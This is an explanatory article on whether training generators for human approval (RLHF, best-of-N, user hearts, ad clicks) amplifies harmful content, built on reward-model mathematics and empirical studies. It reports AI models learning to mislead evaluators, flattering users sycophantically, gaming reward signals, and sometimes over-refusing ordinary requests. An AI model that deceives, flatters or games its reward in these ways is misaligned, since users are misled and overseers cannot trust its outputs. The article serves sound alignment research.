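# Whether optimising generated content for human approval can select for harmful content

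## What does it mean to optimise generated content for human approval?

Developers use human approval to help shape AI systems that write text or make images. After initial training on large collections of data, they show people a system's outputs, record which ones people favour, and use that record to make similar outputs more common. The record, which may consist of votes between two answers, thumbs-up marks, clicks or purchases, is called an approval signal. Some researchers hold that this practice only surfaces agreeable material faster, while others hold that it can reward content that misleads, flatters or manipulates people, even though nobody asked for such content.

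### From a request to a score

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant and asks whether that is a good idea. The model that answers, called the generator, picks its words partly at random, so it can give several replies to the same message. Reply A congratulates him on backing a friend. Reply B is friendly but asks about the lease and the debts. Reply C advises him not to invest.

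*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting feedback from people, fitting a model to that feedback, and optimising the generator against the fitted model. In the most common form of feedback, people read two replies side by side and mark the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this works so well partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

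People cannot judge every reply that a generator will ever produce, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. To get from votes to scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

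$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B (the figures are invented). The odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If 60 of 100 prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 0.41. Only gaps matter, so C's score can be set to zero, which puts B at 0.41 and A at 1.50. Although nobody has compared A with C, the formula predicts that raters would prefer A at odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to 1, or about 82 times in 100.

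Training reaches such scores by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to reduce its loss. The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the rater's choice. For the votes on A and B above, the average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0, 0.63 with a gap of 2, and 0.56, the lowest possible, with a gap of 1.10.

The formula uses only the raters' choices, not facts about the restaurants. If the raters had preferred the warning, it would have ranked C highest. It also gives A the same score whether a hundred raters each choose A three times out of four, or seventy-five firmly prefer it and twenty-five detest it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the fitting procedure combines their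 choices.

A developer can use the scores when answering a message or during training. In best-of-N sampling, the generator produces N replies to each message and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the replies are A, B and C, the man with the savings receives the one that congratulates him. This method doesn't change the generator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer adjusts the generator to make high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty that grows as it drifts from the base model, meaning the generator before any optimisation for approval. A larger N, longer training and a weaker penalty all increase the optimisation pressure. The effect of that pressure on the share of harmful replies depends on how harm and approval are related among the available replies.

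### Whose approval, and in what form

Paid annotators supply much of the feedback. They follow written guidelines and often rate how strongly they prefer one reply over another on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss. Volunteers do similar work on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors ask two models the same question and vote on the answers.

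Approval can also come from the users of a finished product. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, but the chatbot has enough traffic that the team could collect a million labelled examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and train a reward model on them. They make a serious argument that a system that serves users should learn from them, because users have purposes of their own, whereas annotators apply rules that researchers wrote. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was also associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week.

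Developers can infer approval from users' behaviour instead of asking for their opinions. An early example, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), used conversation length and users' requests for a fresh reply as labels, alongside star ratings. In advertising, the behaviour measured is more closely tied to revenue. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) took old advertisements that differed only in their wording, counted the version with more clicks per view as the winner of a Bradley-Terry comparison, and trained a text generator on the results. In a ten-week trial in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers, those given the new generator had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those whose generator only imitated well-made advertisements. The advertisers wanted purchases,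 but the team used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal.

Behavioural signals such as clicks are far more plentiful than annotators' votes, but they involve less judgement. An annotator has at least read both replies with their quality in mind, whereas a click doesn't show whether the reader was glad of it an hour later. The advertiser, rather than the reader, also pays for the text.

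### What people want, what they approve, what the model predicts

"Approval" can mean three different quantities, and most confusion about the subject comes from treating them as the same. The first is considered judgement, which is what a person would want after checking everything relevant, such as the man's view of the reply once he has seen the restaurant's accounts. The second is what he approves of in the moment, with a minute to spare and his mind half made up. The third is the reward model's score, which is a prediction of approval.

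In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured each separately. In one task, a generator wrote short programs, and ten students of computing or electronics judged whether the programs worked.

| Quantity | Name in Wen and colleagues | Measurement in the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgement | Oracle reward | The program passes every prepared test, 34 on average |
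| Approval | Human reward | A student with ten minutes, free to run tests, thinks the program correct |
| Predicted approval | Training reward | The program passes the two simplest tests |

The two-test score correlated with the students' verdicts more strongly than actual correctness did (0.59 versus 0.49). Its correlation was nearly as high as that between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63). The study covered only ten students and one kind of task, so it does not establish how large the gap is elsewhere, but one would expect the same ordering wherever people judge by quick checks.

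The gap between considered judgement and approval (the judgement gap) has different consequences from the gap between approval and the reward model's prediction of it (the prediction gap). When a generator exploits the prediction gap, the reward model gives a high score to something that people dislike on sight, and as Wen and colleagues note, they can then reject it. Exploiting the judgement gap leads to no such rejection, because the people who would have to object approve of the content.

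Considered judgement is the hardest of the three to define. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but two people who had read the same accounts could still disagree about the restaurant because one minds losing money more. Lambert adds that people's preferences change over time and with how the options are displayed on screen. The idea is clear enough for questions of fact but may be meaningless for poems.

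### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reports that Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Predicted approval is a measure of approval, and approval is a measure of considered judgement, so optimisation can make either one a worse measure.

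*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which the highest-scoring reply owes its score partly to quality and partly to random noise. In extremal Goodhart, heavy optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone produces a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, and adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party games the measure for its own ends.

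Optimising a noisy score can be harmless. If the score equals true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal spread, each extra point of score brings half a point of true value on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that Goodhart's law stays weak when errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of true value, so that very large errors are more common than very large true values, then a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring items.

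Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for the turning point in experiments on models of the GPT-3 generation. Votes from people in the numbers they needed would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the public. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which the team trained smaller reward models, and they then pursued the smaller models' scores by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score went on climbing while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N the large model's score followed the curve

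$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is a measure of how far the selected replies have moved from the generator's usual output (the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The team settled on this form with data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at N up to 60,000. Noise of the harmless normal kind cannot produce a fall, as Gao and colleagues point out, so something worse was at work. Their public was a model throughout, however. The curve therefore describes the prediction gap, and no one checked whether the replies were true or did anybody good.

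Han and colleagues worked with real users. They trained versions of the Meta chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts and fixed weights on helpfulness and safety, then tested each version on at least a million prompts. A moderate weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and an aggressive one raised it by 28%. The helpfulness score fell by 4% under the moderate weight and by 16% under the aggressive one, and safety also declined, although the paper's introduction describes both as maintained. Users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The aggressive version used the word in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. This is a nearly pure case of causal Goodhart, because goodbyes are correlated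 with good conversations but don't cause them.

Needless goodbyes are harmless, but two other findings from the same work are more relevant to harm. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, since users seldom react to a refusal with a heart.

### What counts as harmful

Content counts as harmful here if it is false, sycophantic or manipulative, or if it damages the user or other people. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's claim, choice or self-image when correction or doubt is called for. Reply A is an example if the restaurant is failing. Manipulation means influencing people in ways that bypass or mislead their judgement. An accurate reply can still do damage, for instance by explaining how to hurt someone, and the person hurt may not be among those who rated it. Padding, stock phrases and excess cheer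 can be annoying but don't count as harmful.

### The filter view and the incentive view

On the filter view, optimising for approval selects among replies the base model could already give. Best-of-N picks one of them, and RLHF makes some of them more frequent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives this view some theoretical support. In its analysis, optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create one, so the bias must come from the learned reward and, behind that, from the raters' preferences. If raters like flattery, optimisation will produce more of it. On the filter view, other faults come from the deployer. For example, some chatbots in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process. Lambert thinks it inaccurate to blame the training method for this, because the developers' own guidelines had set the balance between caution and help.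 Anyone who accepts the filter view will look for better raters and better aims, and will be reluctant to give up a method that lets people show what they want without having to spell it out.

The incentive view starts from the gap between what people approve of, which is what a reward model learns, and what is good. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF will actively encourage misleading behaviour wherever people can be tricked into giving positive feedback. Wen and colleagues coined the term "unintended sophistry" for a generator becoming more convincing without becoming more correct, even though nothing in its training instructs it to deceive. On this view, it is wrong to attribute the result to "people's tastes", because a rater who prefers a confident wrong answer has missed an error, not shown a preference for falsehood. Good intentions also offer limited protection, as OpenAI found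 when its April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Both camps can accept the theorem of Shapira and colleagues, since a bias in the raters' votes may reflect what the raters want or what they failed to see. The camps disagree about whether people would withdraw their approval after checking the content, and about whether training can make a model routinely use a trick that the base model almost never uses.

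The filter view is right only if, in the great majority of cases, raters would still approve of a reply after checking it. Harmful replies would have to earn no more approval than sound replies to the same request, except where raters knowingly want them or a deployer sets out to get them. Changing the raters or the aims would then remove most of the harm. The incentive view could hold even if people favour sound content on the whole. It requires that, for some sizeable class of requests, a harmful reply earns more approval because the rater cannot see the harm, that the generator can produce such replies, and that training leads it to do so without instruction. Harm should then grow with optimisation pressure even when the raters are honest and the developer means well, and it should grow most where checking is hardest.

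## When does selecting for approval increase harmful content?

Suppose a generator gives manipulative replies 10% of the time and honest ones 90% of the time. Users approve of 80% of the manipulative replies and 60% of the honest ones. The developer keeps only the approved replies and retrains the generator to imitate them, so that its next replies contain the two kinds in the same proportions. (The figures are invented.)

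Of 100 replies, users approve of 8 manipulative ones and 54 honest ones, so 8 in 62 of the retrained generator's replies (12.9%) are manipulative. Each further round multiplies the odds of a manipulative reply by 4/3, the ratio of the two approval rates (80% and 60%). Manipulative replies become the majority in the eighth round and make up about 66% of the output after ten.

Nobody in this example wanted manipulation, and most replies in the first retraining set were honest. The developer's statistics would look encouraging throughout, because the overall approval rate rises from 62% to 73%.

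If users like manipulative replies less, the same procedure has a different result:

| Approval of manipulative replies | Approval of honest replies | Odds multiplied each round by | Manipulative share after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 4/3 | 12.9% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 60% | 5/6 | 8.5% | 1.8% |

Only the ratio of the two approval rates matters. In the last row, users approve of half of all manipulative replies, but selection removes nearly all of them because users approve of honest replies more often. When approval is rare, a tiny difference between the rates can increase the manipulative share. If users left a heart on 0.4% of manipulative messages and 0.3% of honest ones, that share would grow exactly as it does in the first row.

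### Retraining loops outside the example

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that if people curate a generator's outputs according to some reward, and each new generator trains on what they kept, the expected reward rises to its maximum. This loop can arise without any developer planning it. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several versions of a picture, users publish the one they like, and later models may train on the published images. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) points to JourneyDB, a dataset of images that people generated and curated on Midjourney's Discord server.

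The invented example includes no fresh data, which would change the outcome considerably. If half of each round's training material came from an outside source that was 10% manipulative, the manipulative share would settle at about 14% instead of continuing to grow. If only a fifth came from that source, it would settle at about 38%.

The example also holds people's tastes fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes shift towards whatever people have been seeing. When training relied entirely on curated outputs, one kind of output eventually took over, and which one depended on an initial advantage. With enough outside data, training reached the same end point wherever it started. Without outside data, a harmful style could therefore win because it was slightly ahead early on, and people's approval of it would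 result partly from their exposure to it.

There is also evidence against runaway growth. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes experiments in which each new model learned from its predecessor's outputs. In most settings a trait stayed at the same level or faded, since each imitation loses something. Where a trait did grow, the text tended to degrade as well; for instance, sentences became much shorter. This is reassuring about imitation alone, which has no step at which people favour the trait. The arithmetic above would also predict little growth in that case. The paper advises companies that keep retraining their models to watch for undesirable traits that human graders are likely to rate highly, such as exaggerated positivity.

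### The general rule for RLHF

After $k$ rounds of the retraining example, a reply that users approve of with probability $a$ has had its weight multiplied by $a^k$, which is the same as $e^{k \log a}$. RLHF leads to a formula of the same shape. A developer who maximises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, would ideally arrive at this generator:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}}{Z_k(x)}$$

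Here $x$ is the user's message and $y$ is a possible reply. The base model gives that reply with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and the reply's score is $r(x,y)$. The number $k$ is the optimisation pressure, which grows as the penalty weakens. Dividing by $Z_k(x)$, the average of $e^{k\,r}$ over the base model's replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. The retraining example is the case where the score is the logarithm of the approval rate and $k$ is the number of rounds.

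Shapira and colleagues, who write $\beta$ for the pressure, use this formula to work out what happens to any trait of the replies. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a reply has the harmful trait and 0 if it does not, so that its average is the share of harmful replies. Their first theorem gives the change in that share:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; e^{k r}\right)}{Z_k}$$

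The covariance is positive when harmful replies have a higher average weight $e^{kr}$ than the base model's replies to the message as a whole, and negative when they have a lower one. Since $Z_k$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether harmful content increases or decreases. The right-hand side depends only on the base model and the scores, so in the ideal case a developer could predict the direction before training anything, by sampling replies from the base model and scoring them.

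For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the formula becomes

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_k}$$

where $p$ is the share of the base model's replies that have the trait, $m_1$ is the average weight of those replies, and $m_0$ is the average weight of the others. In the first round of the retraining example this comes to 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.62, or 0.029, which is the rise from 10% to 12.9%.

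The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half of the replies have the trait. It is close to zero when the base model almost never has the trait, because selection then has few examples to favour. A trick that appears once in a million replies would appear about 18 times in a million after ten rounds at 4/3, and would need 48 rounds to reach half of the output. The factor is also close to zero when nearly every reply has the trait, because the trait can hardly become more common. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues conclude that the optimiser has little to amplify when the base model is confident of a fact whatever the user believes. The increases should probably be largest on questions where the base model is uncertain.

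If the base model never gives a particular reply, the formula assigns that reply a probability of zero, however strong the optimisation pressure. This is the mathematical basis of the filter view. However, the formula describes a perfect optimiser, and real training may still produce such replies.

### The same rule for best-of-N

Best-of-N has its own theorem, and it holds exactly, without the assumption of a perfect optimiser:

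$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N \operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

$U$ is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher than a given reply. A reply wins if none of the other $N-1$ draws scores higher, which has probability $U^{N-1}$. Harmful replies become more common if their average value of $U^{N-1}$ is higher than that of harmless replies. For large $N$, this means that harmful replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies.

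In the earlier example of the man who wants to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, suppose the base model congratulates him in 10% of its replies and this reply outscores all the others. Best-of-N then congratulates him if at least one of the N draws does. The probability of this is $1 - 0.9^N$, which is 34% for N = 4 and 81% for N = 16. The calculation uses a formula from *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). The chance of selecting a reply is $F^N - (F^-)^N$, where $F$ is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher and $F^-$ is the share that score strictly lower.

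Unlike RLHF, best-of-N ignores how much raters prefer one reply to another, so congratulation wins just as often when they slightly prefer it as when they strongly prefer it. Also unlike RLHF, best-of-N cannot raise the probability of any reply more than N-fold, because $U^{N-1}$ never exceeds one. If 1% of replies are harmful, choosing the best of four can raise that rate to at most 4%.

### Light pressure and heavy pressure

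When the pressure on the generator is light, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, and the change in the harmful share is approximately

$$k\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward tilt: the average score of the base model's harmful replies minus the average score of its other replies to the same message. A positive tilt raises the share and a negative tilt lowers it. Over a whole set of messages the relevant quantity is the average of $p(1-p)\Delta$, so a strong tilt on a few messages can outweigh a weak opposite tilt on many.

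Heavy pressure is less predictable, because $e^{kr}$ grows so fast that a few replies with very high scores can dominate the average. Imagine that every honest reply scores 1. Of the manipulative replies, 95% are clumsy and score 0, but 5% are masterful and score 3. The manipulative replies average only 0.15, which gives a tilt of −0.85, and a developer who looked at averages would conclude that selection works against manipulation. Starting from a 10% share, the formulas give these results:

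| Method | No selection | Light | Heavier | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, ideal case | 10% | 7.4% (k = 1) | 24% (k = 2) | 69% (k = 3) |
| Best-of-N | 10% | 2.0% (N = 4) | 10% (N = 21) | 39% (N = 100) |

A test under weak selection for approval would have correctly found that selection reduced manipulation, because clumsy manipulative replies disappear first. Skilfully manipulative replies spread later, as selection pressure increases.

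Harmful content can also increase under weak optimisation pressure and then decrease as the pressure grows. In a counterexample that Shapira and colleagues construct, sycophantic replies all score 1 and most corrections score 0, but a few corrections score very high and dominate under strong enough pressure. They also prove that, at any level of pressure, the harmful share is rising if harm and score are positively correlated among the replies the generator gives at that level. Measuring this correlation only on the base model is therefore a poor way to predict the effect of a long training run.

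For best-of-N and related methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true quality changes direction at most once as selection pressure increases. Quality may rise and then fall, which the paper calls reward hacking, or fall and then rise, which it calls reward grokking. So even if quality is improving at N = 4 and N = 8, it may decline at higher N.

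### How votes produce a tilt

The reward tilt comes from the votes used to train the reward model. Only votes between a harmful reply and a sound one can create it, since a vote between two flattering replies doesn't show whether raters prefer flattery to correction. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has learned them perfectly, the tilt equals the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the harmful reply, averaged over these mixed pairs.

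Counting wins can therefore be a misleading way to predict whether optimisation will increase flattery. Suppose 95% of flattering replies beat a correction 60 times in 100, while the other 5% are so grotesque that they win once in 10,000. Flattery wins 57% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about −0.08 because the near-certain defeats have very negative log-odds. Light optimisation would therefore slightly reduce flattery. If only 1% of the replies were grotesque, the average would be about +0.31 and flattery would increase.

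When votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, even the sign of the average can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four replies in which the votes favour agreement but the fitted scores favour correction. They also prove that the sign is correct if the lean in the votes is large enough relative to the fitting error.

Collecting more votes of the same kind does not remove a bias that the raters actually have. Pukdee and colleagues studied reward models trained on best-of-N data, in which a judge picks the best of N replies and the developer pairs it with a rejected one. With unlimited data and an independently drawn rejected reply, the learned scores rank every pair of replies exactly as the judge's hidden preferences do. In the two versions developers use in practice, the match is approximate and improves as N grows. If raters favour agreement, out of kindness or because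 they share the user's mistake, a better reward model will reproduce that bias more faithfully.

### How often the tilt is positive

Shapira and colleagues tested how common positive tilt is by adding signs of the user's opinion to questions from standard tests of factual knowledge. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. In other prompts, the model has already answered and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

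On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often on the "Are you sure?" prompts than on the others. The proportion was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so using a bigger reward model within that range did not help.

The team then tested whether the tilt predicts the effect of selection. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama 3 family. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative tilt. Some agreement was likely, since they used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the replies. But it was not guaranteed, because they had measured the tilt on replies from a different generator.

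In these findings, approval rewards sycophancy in some cases but not all. The scores favoured correction on most prompts, yet a version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version without it. This may be because the scores strongly favoured sycophancy on the minority of prompts where they did favour it. The different reward used in training may also explain it, since the team used an off-the-shelf model.

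The estimate of 30–40% has several weaknesses. The 128 replies were not what the generator would normally have written, because the team told it either to support the user's view without admitting it could be wrong, or to put accuracy first. An instruction to be supportive probably makes a reply warmer as well as more agreeable, and the team did not control for length or tone, so part of the measured tilt may reflect a preference for warmth. In one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt is about a favourite colour; agreeing is not an error in these cases. The reward models are also small by commercial standards. The figure shows that positive tilt is common in public reward models, but it is not an estimate for any deployed product.

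The theorems have limits of their own. They assume a reward model that has learned from unlimited votes and an optimiser that reaches the exact optimum. With a finite number of votes, the reward model also makes mistakes that no rater made, and optimisation finds those too. (The paper proposes a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but the team did not test it in training.)

### Rising and falling quality

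The mistakes of the reward model explain the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Alongside their curve for best-of-N, they found one for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take new values. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain has gone at $e$, or about 2.7, times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-N.

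Under best-of-N, the distance $d$ from the starting model grows very slowly as N increases. The divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, and $d$ is its square root, which is about 0.8 for N = 4, 1.4 for N = 16, 2.4 for N = 1,000 and 3.2 for N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using the divergence to compare optimisation pressure across the two methods.

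With larger reward models, $\beta$ was smaller and quality fell more slowly. Reward models of any size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same distance from the starting model. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve quality at any given distance, though the researchers noted that this result might depend on their settings. They attributed most of the decline in quality to extremal Goodhart. Their models were too weak to game the score deliberately, and they expected that the curves might break down for models that could.

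Later work finds a similar pattern in methods that train the generator directly on votes, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, fits these methods well when quality is measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

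*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a steeper decline in a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the training reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 examples, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked had risen from 0.84 to 0.98. These figures compare a proxy with correctness and don't measure human approval, but a client without legal training would have trouble rejecting such answers on sight.

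### Where the turning point lies

There is no general rule for how much optimisation pressure is safe. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N began to do damage beyond N = 16. A quarter of the labels in that experiment were wrong, about the rate at which real annotators disagree. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from their starting point without immediate collapse, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family over-optimised severely at a similar distance. The training method did not penalise models for moving away from their starting point, which may explain why the result is less regular than the one Gao and colleagues obtained for two sizes of generator.

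Theoretical results support moderate selection but don't give a specific level. A softened version of best-of-N picks one of the N replies at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that if the reward model is perfect, it is best to always take the top-scoring reply. If the reward model has errors, there is a best degree of selectiveness for each N, and it is less strict than always taking the top reply.

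The most direct successor to the 2022 curves relates pressure to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the task as choosing among replies whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. They prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the limit on the divergence from the base model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $q$ is the chance that any given reply is relevant to a given message. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Raising the pressure $K$ beyond the logarithm of the data therefore buys no further gain and risks a loss.

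To test this, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the public and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then ran best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The peak gain grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation with noise-free labels. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well. More data therefore helps only modestly. If every reply is relevant, the square-root rule alone implies that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the attainable gain by about 40%.

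As in the 2022 study, Aouad and colleagues used no human votes, and they list human preferences as something still to be tested. This matters because a positive tilt in the votes makes the harmful share grow from the first step, whereas the curves begin with a stretch in which more pressure improves the replies, so a developer can hope to stop at the peak. And if the model standing in for the public also rates flattery highly, the curve will keep rising as the replies become more sycophantic.

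## Do people approve of harmful content more than of sound content?

Whether people prefer a harmful reply to a sound one depends on the kind of harm. Raters usually reject invented facts and abuse when they can recognise them. But they slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, and this preference can be large when the reply is about the user's own conduct.

### Evidence that approval favours sound content

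The best-known evidence in favour of human approval comes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained with RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the internet. About 40 contractors wrote sample replies for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on these rankings.

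Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and it was also more truthful. In tasks such as summarising, where a reply should add nothing to the supplied text, GPT-3 invented material 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often, though the InstructGPT paper elsewhere describes this gain as small. InstructGPT also wrote about 25% fewer toxic replies when prompted to be respectful. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement, and the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 of its size.

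OpenAI chose these raters partly for their ability to spot harmful output, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Raters had to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these aims conflicted, for instance because someone asked for something dangerous, raters put helpfulness first in the ratings used to train the model. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because Ouyang and colleagues said these were what the researchers really cared about.

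Some of InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 may not come from optimising for approval. InstructGPT was first trained to imitate contractors' sample replies, before any ranking, and that alone could have made it more truthful. The drop in invented material was measured on tasks where raters had the source text on screen and could see what was invented. There is almost no evidence on bad advice, because harmful advice was too rare in the customers' prompts to show a difference between models. The team had also dropped a general "potentially harmful" label because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. InstructGPT also still sometimes treated a false premise in an instruction as true, a fault closely related to sycophancy.

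### Agreement as a predictor of votes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the qualities that win votes. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. It judged, for example, which reply was more truthful, which was more assertive, and which agreed better with the user's stated or implied views. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to the human votes, with the gap between the two scores broken down into features:

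$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters value that feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of votes not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

A single feature of a reply changed the chance that people preferred it by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors in every version of the analysis, although assertiveness was sometimes stronger. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer a reply, so agreeing with the user helps a false reply, but its falsehood counts against it.

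Optimisation amplifies even a six-point advantage. A reply that wins 56% of the time has a score advantage of about 0.24. If such replies made up 10% of the base model's output and did not otherwise differ from the rest, ideal RLHF at a pressure of $k = 5$ would raise their share to about 27%.

A more serious problem with the regression is that agreeing with someone is often correct. Any competent reply will agree with a user who believes that Paris is the capital of France. The votes in this analysis don't show whether raters rewarded agreement with errors or only agreement with people who were right.

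### Convincing agreement against correction

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people approve of errors, using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that convincingly agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why the belief was wrong. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

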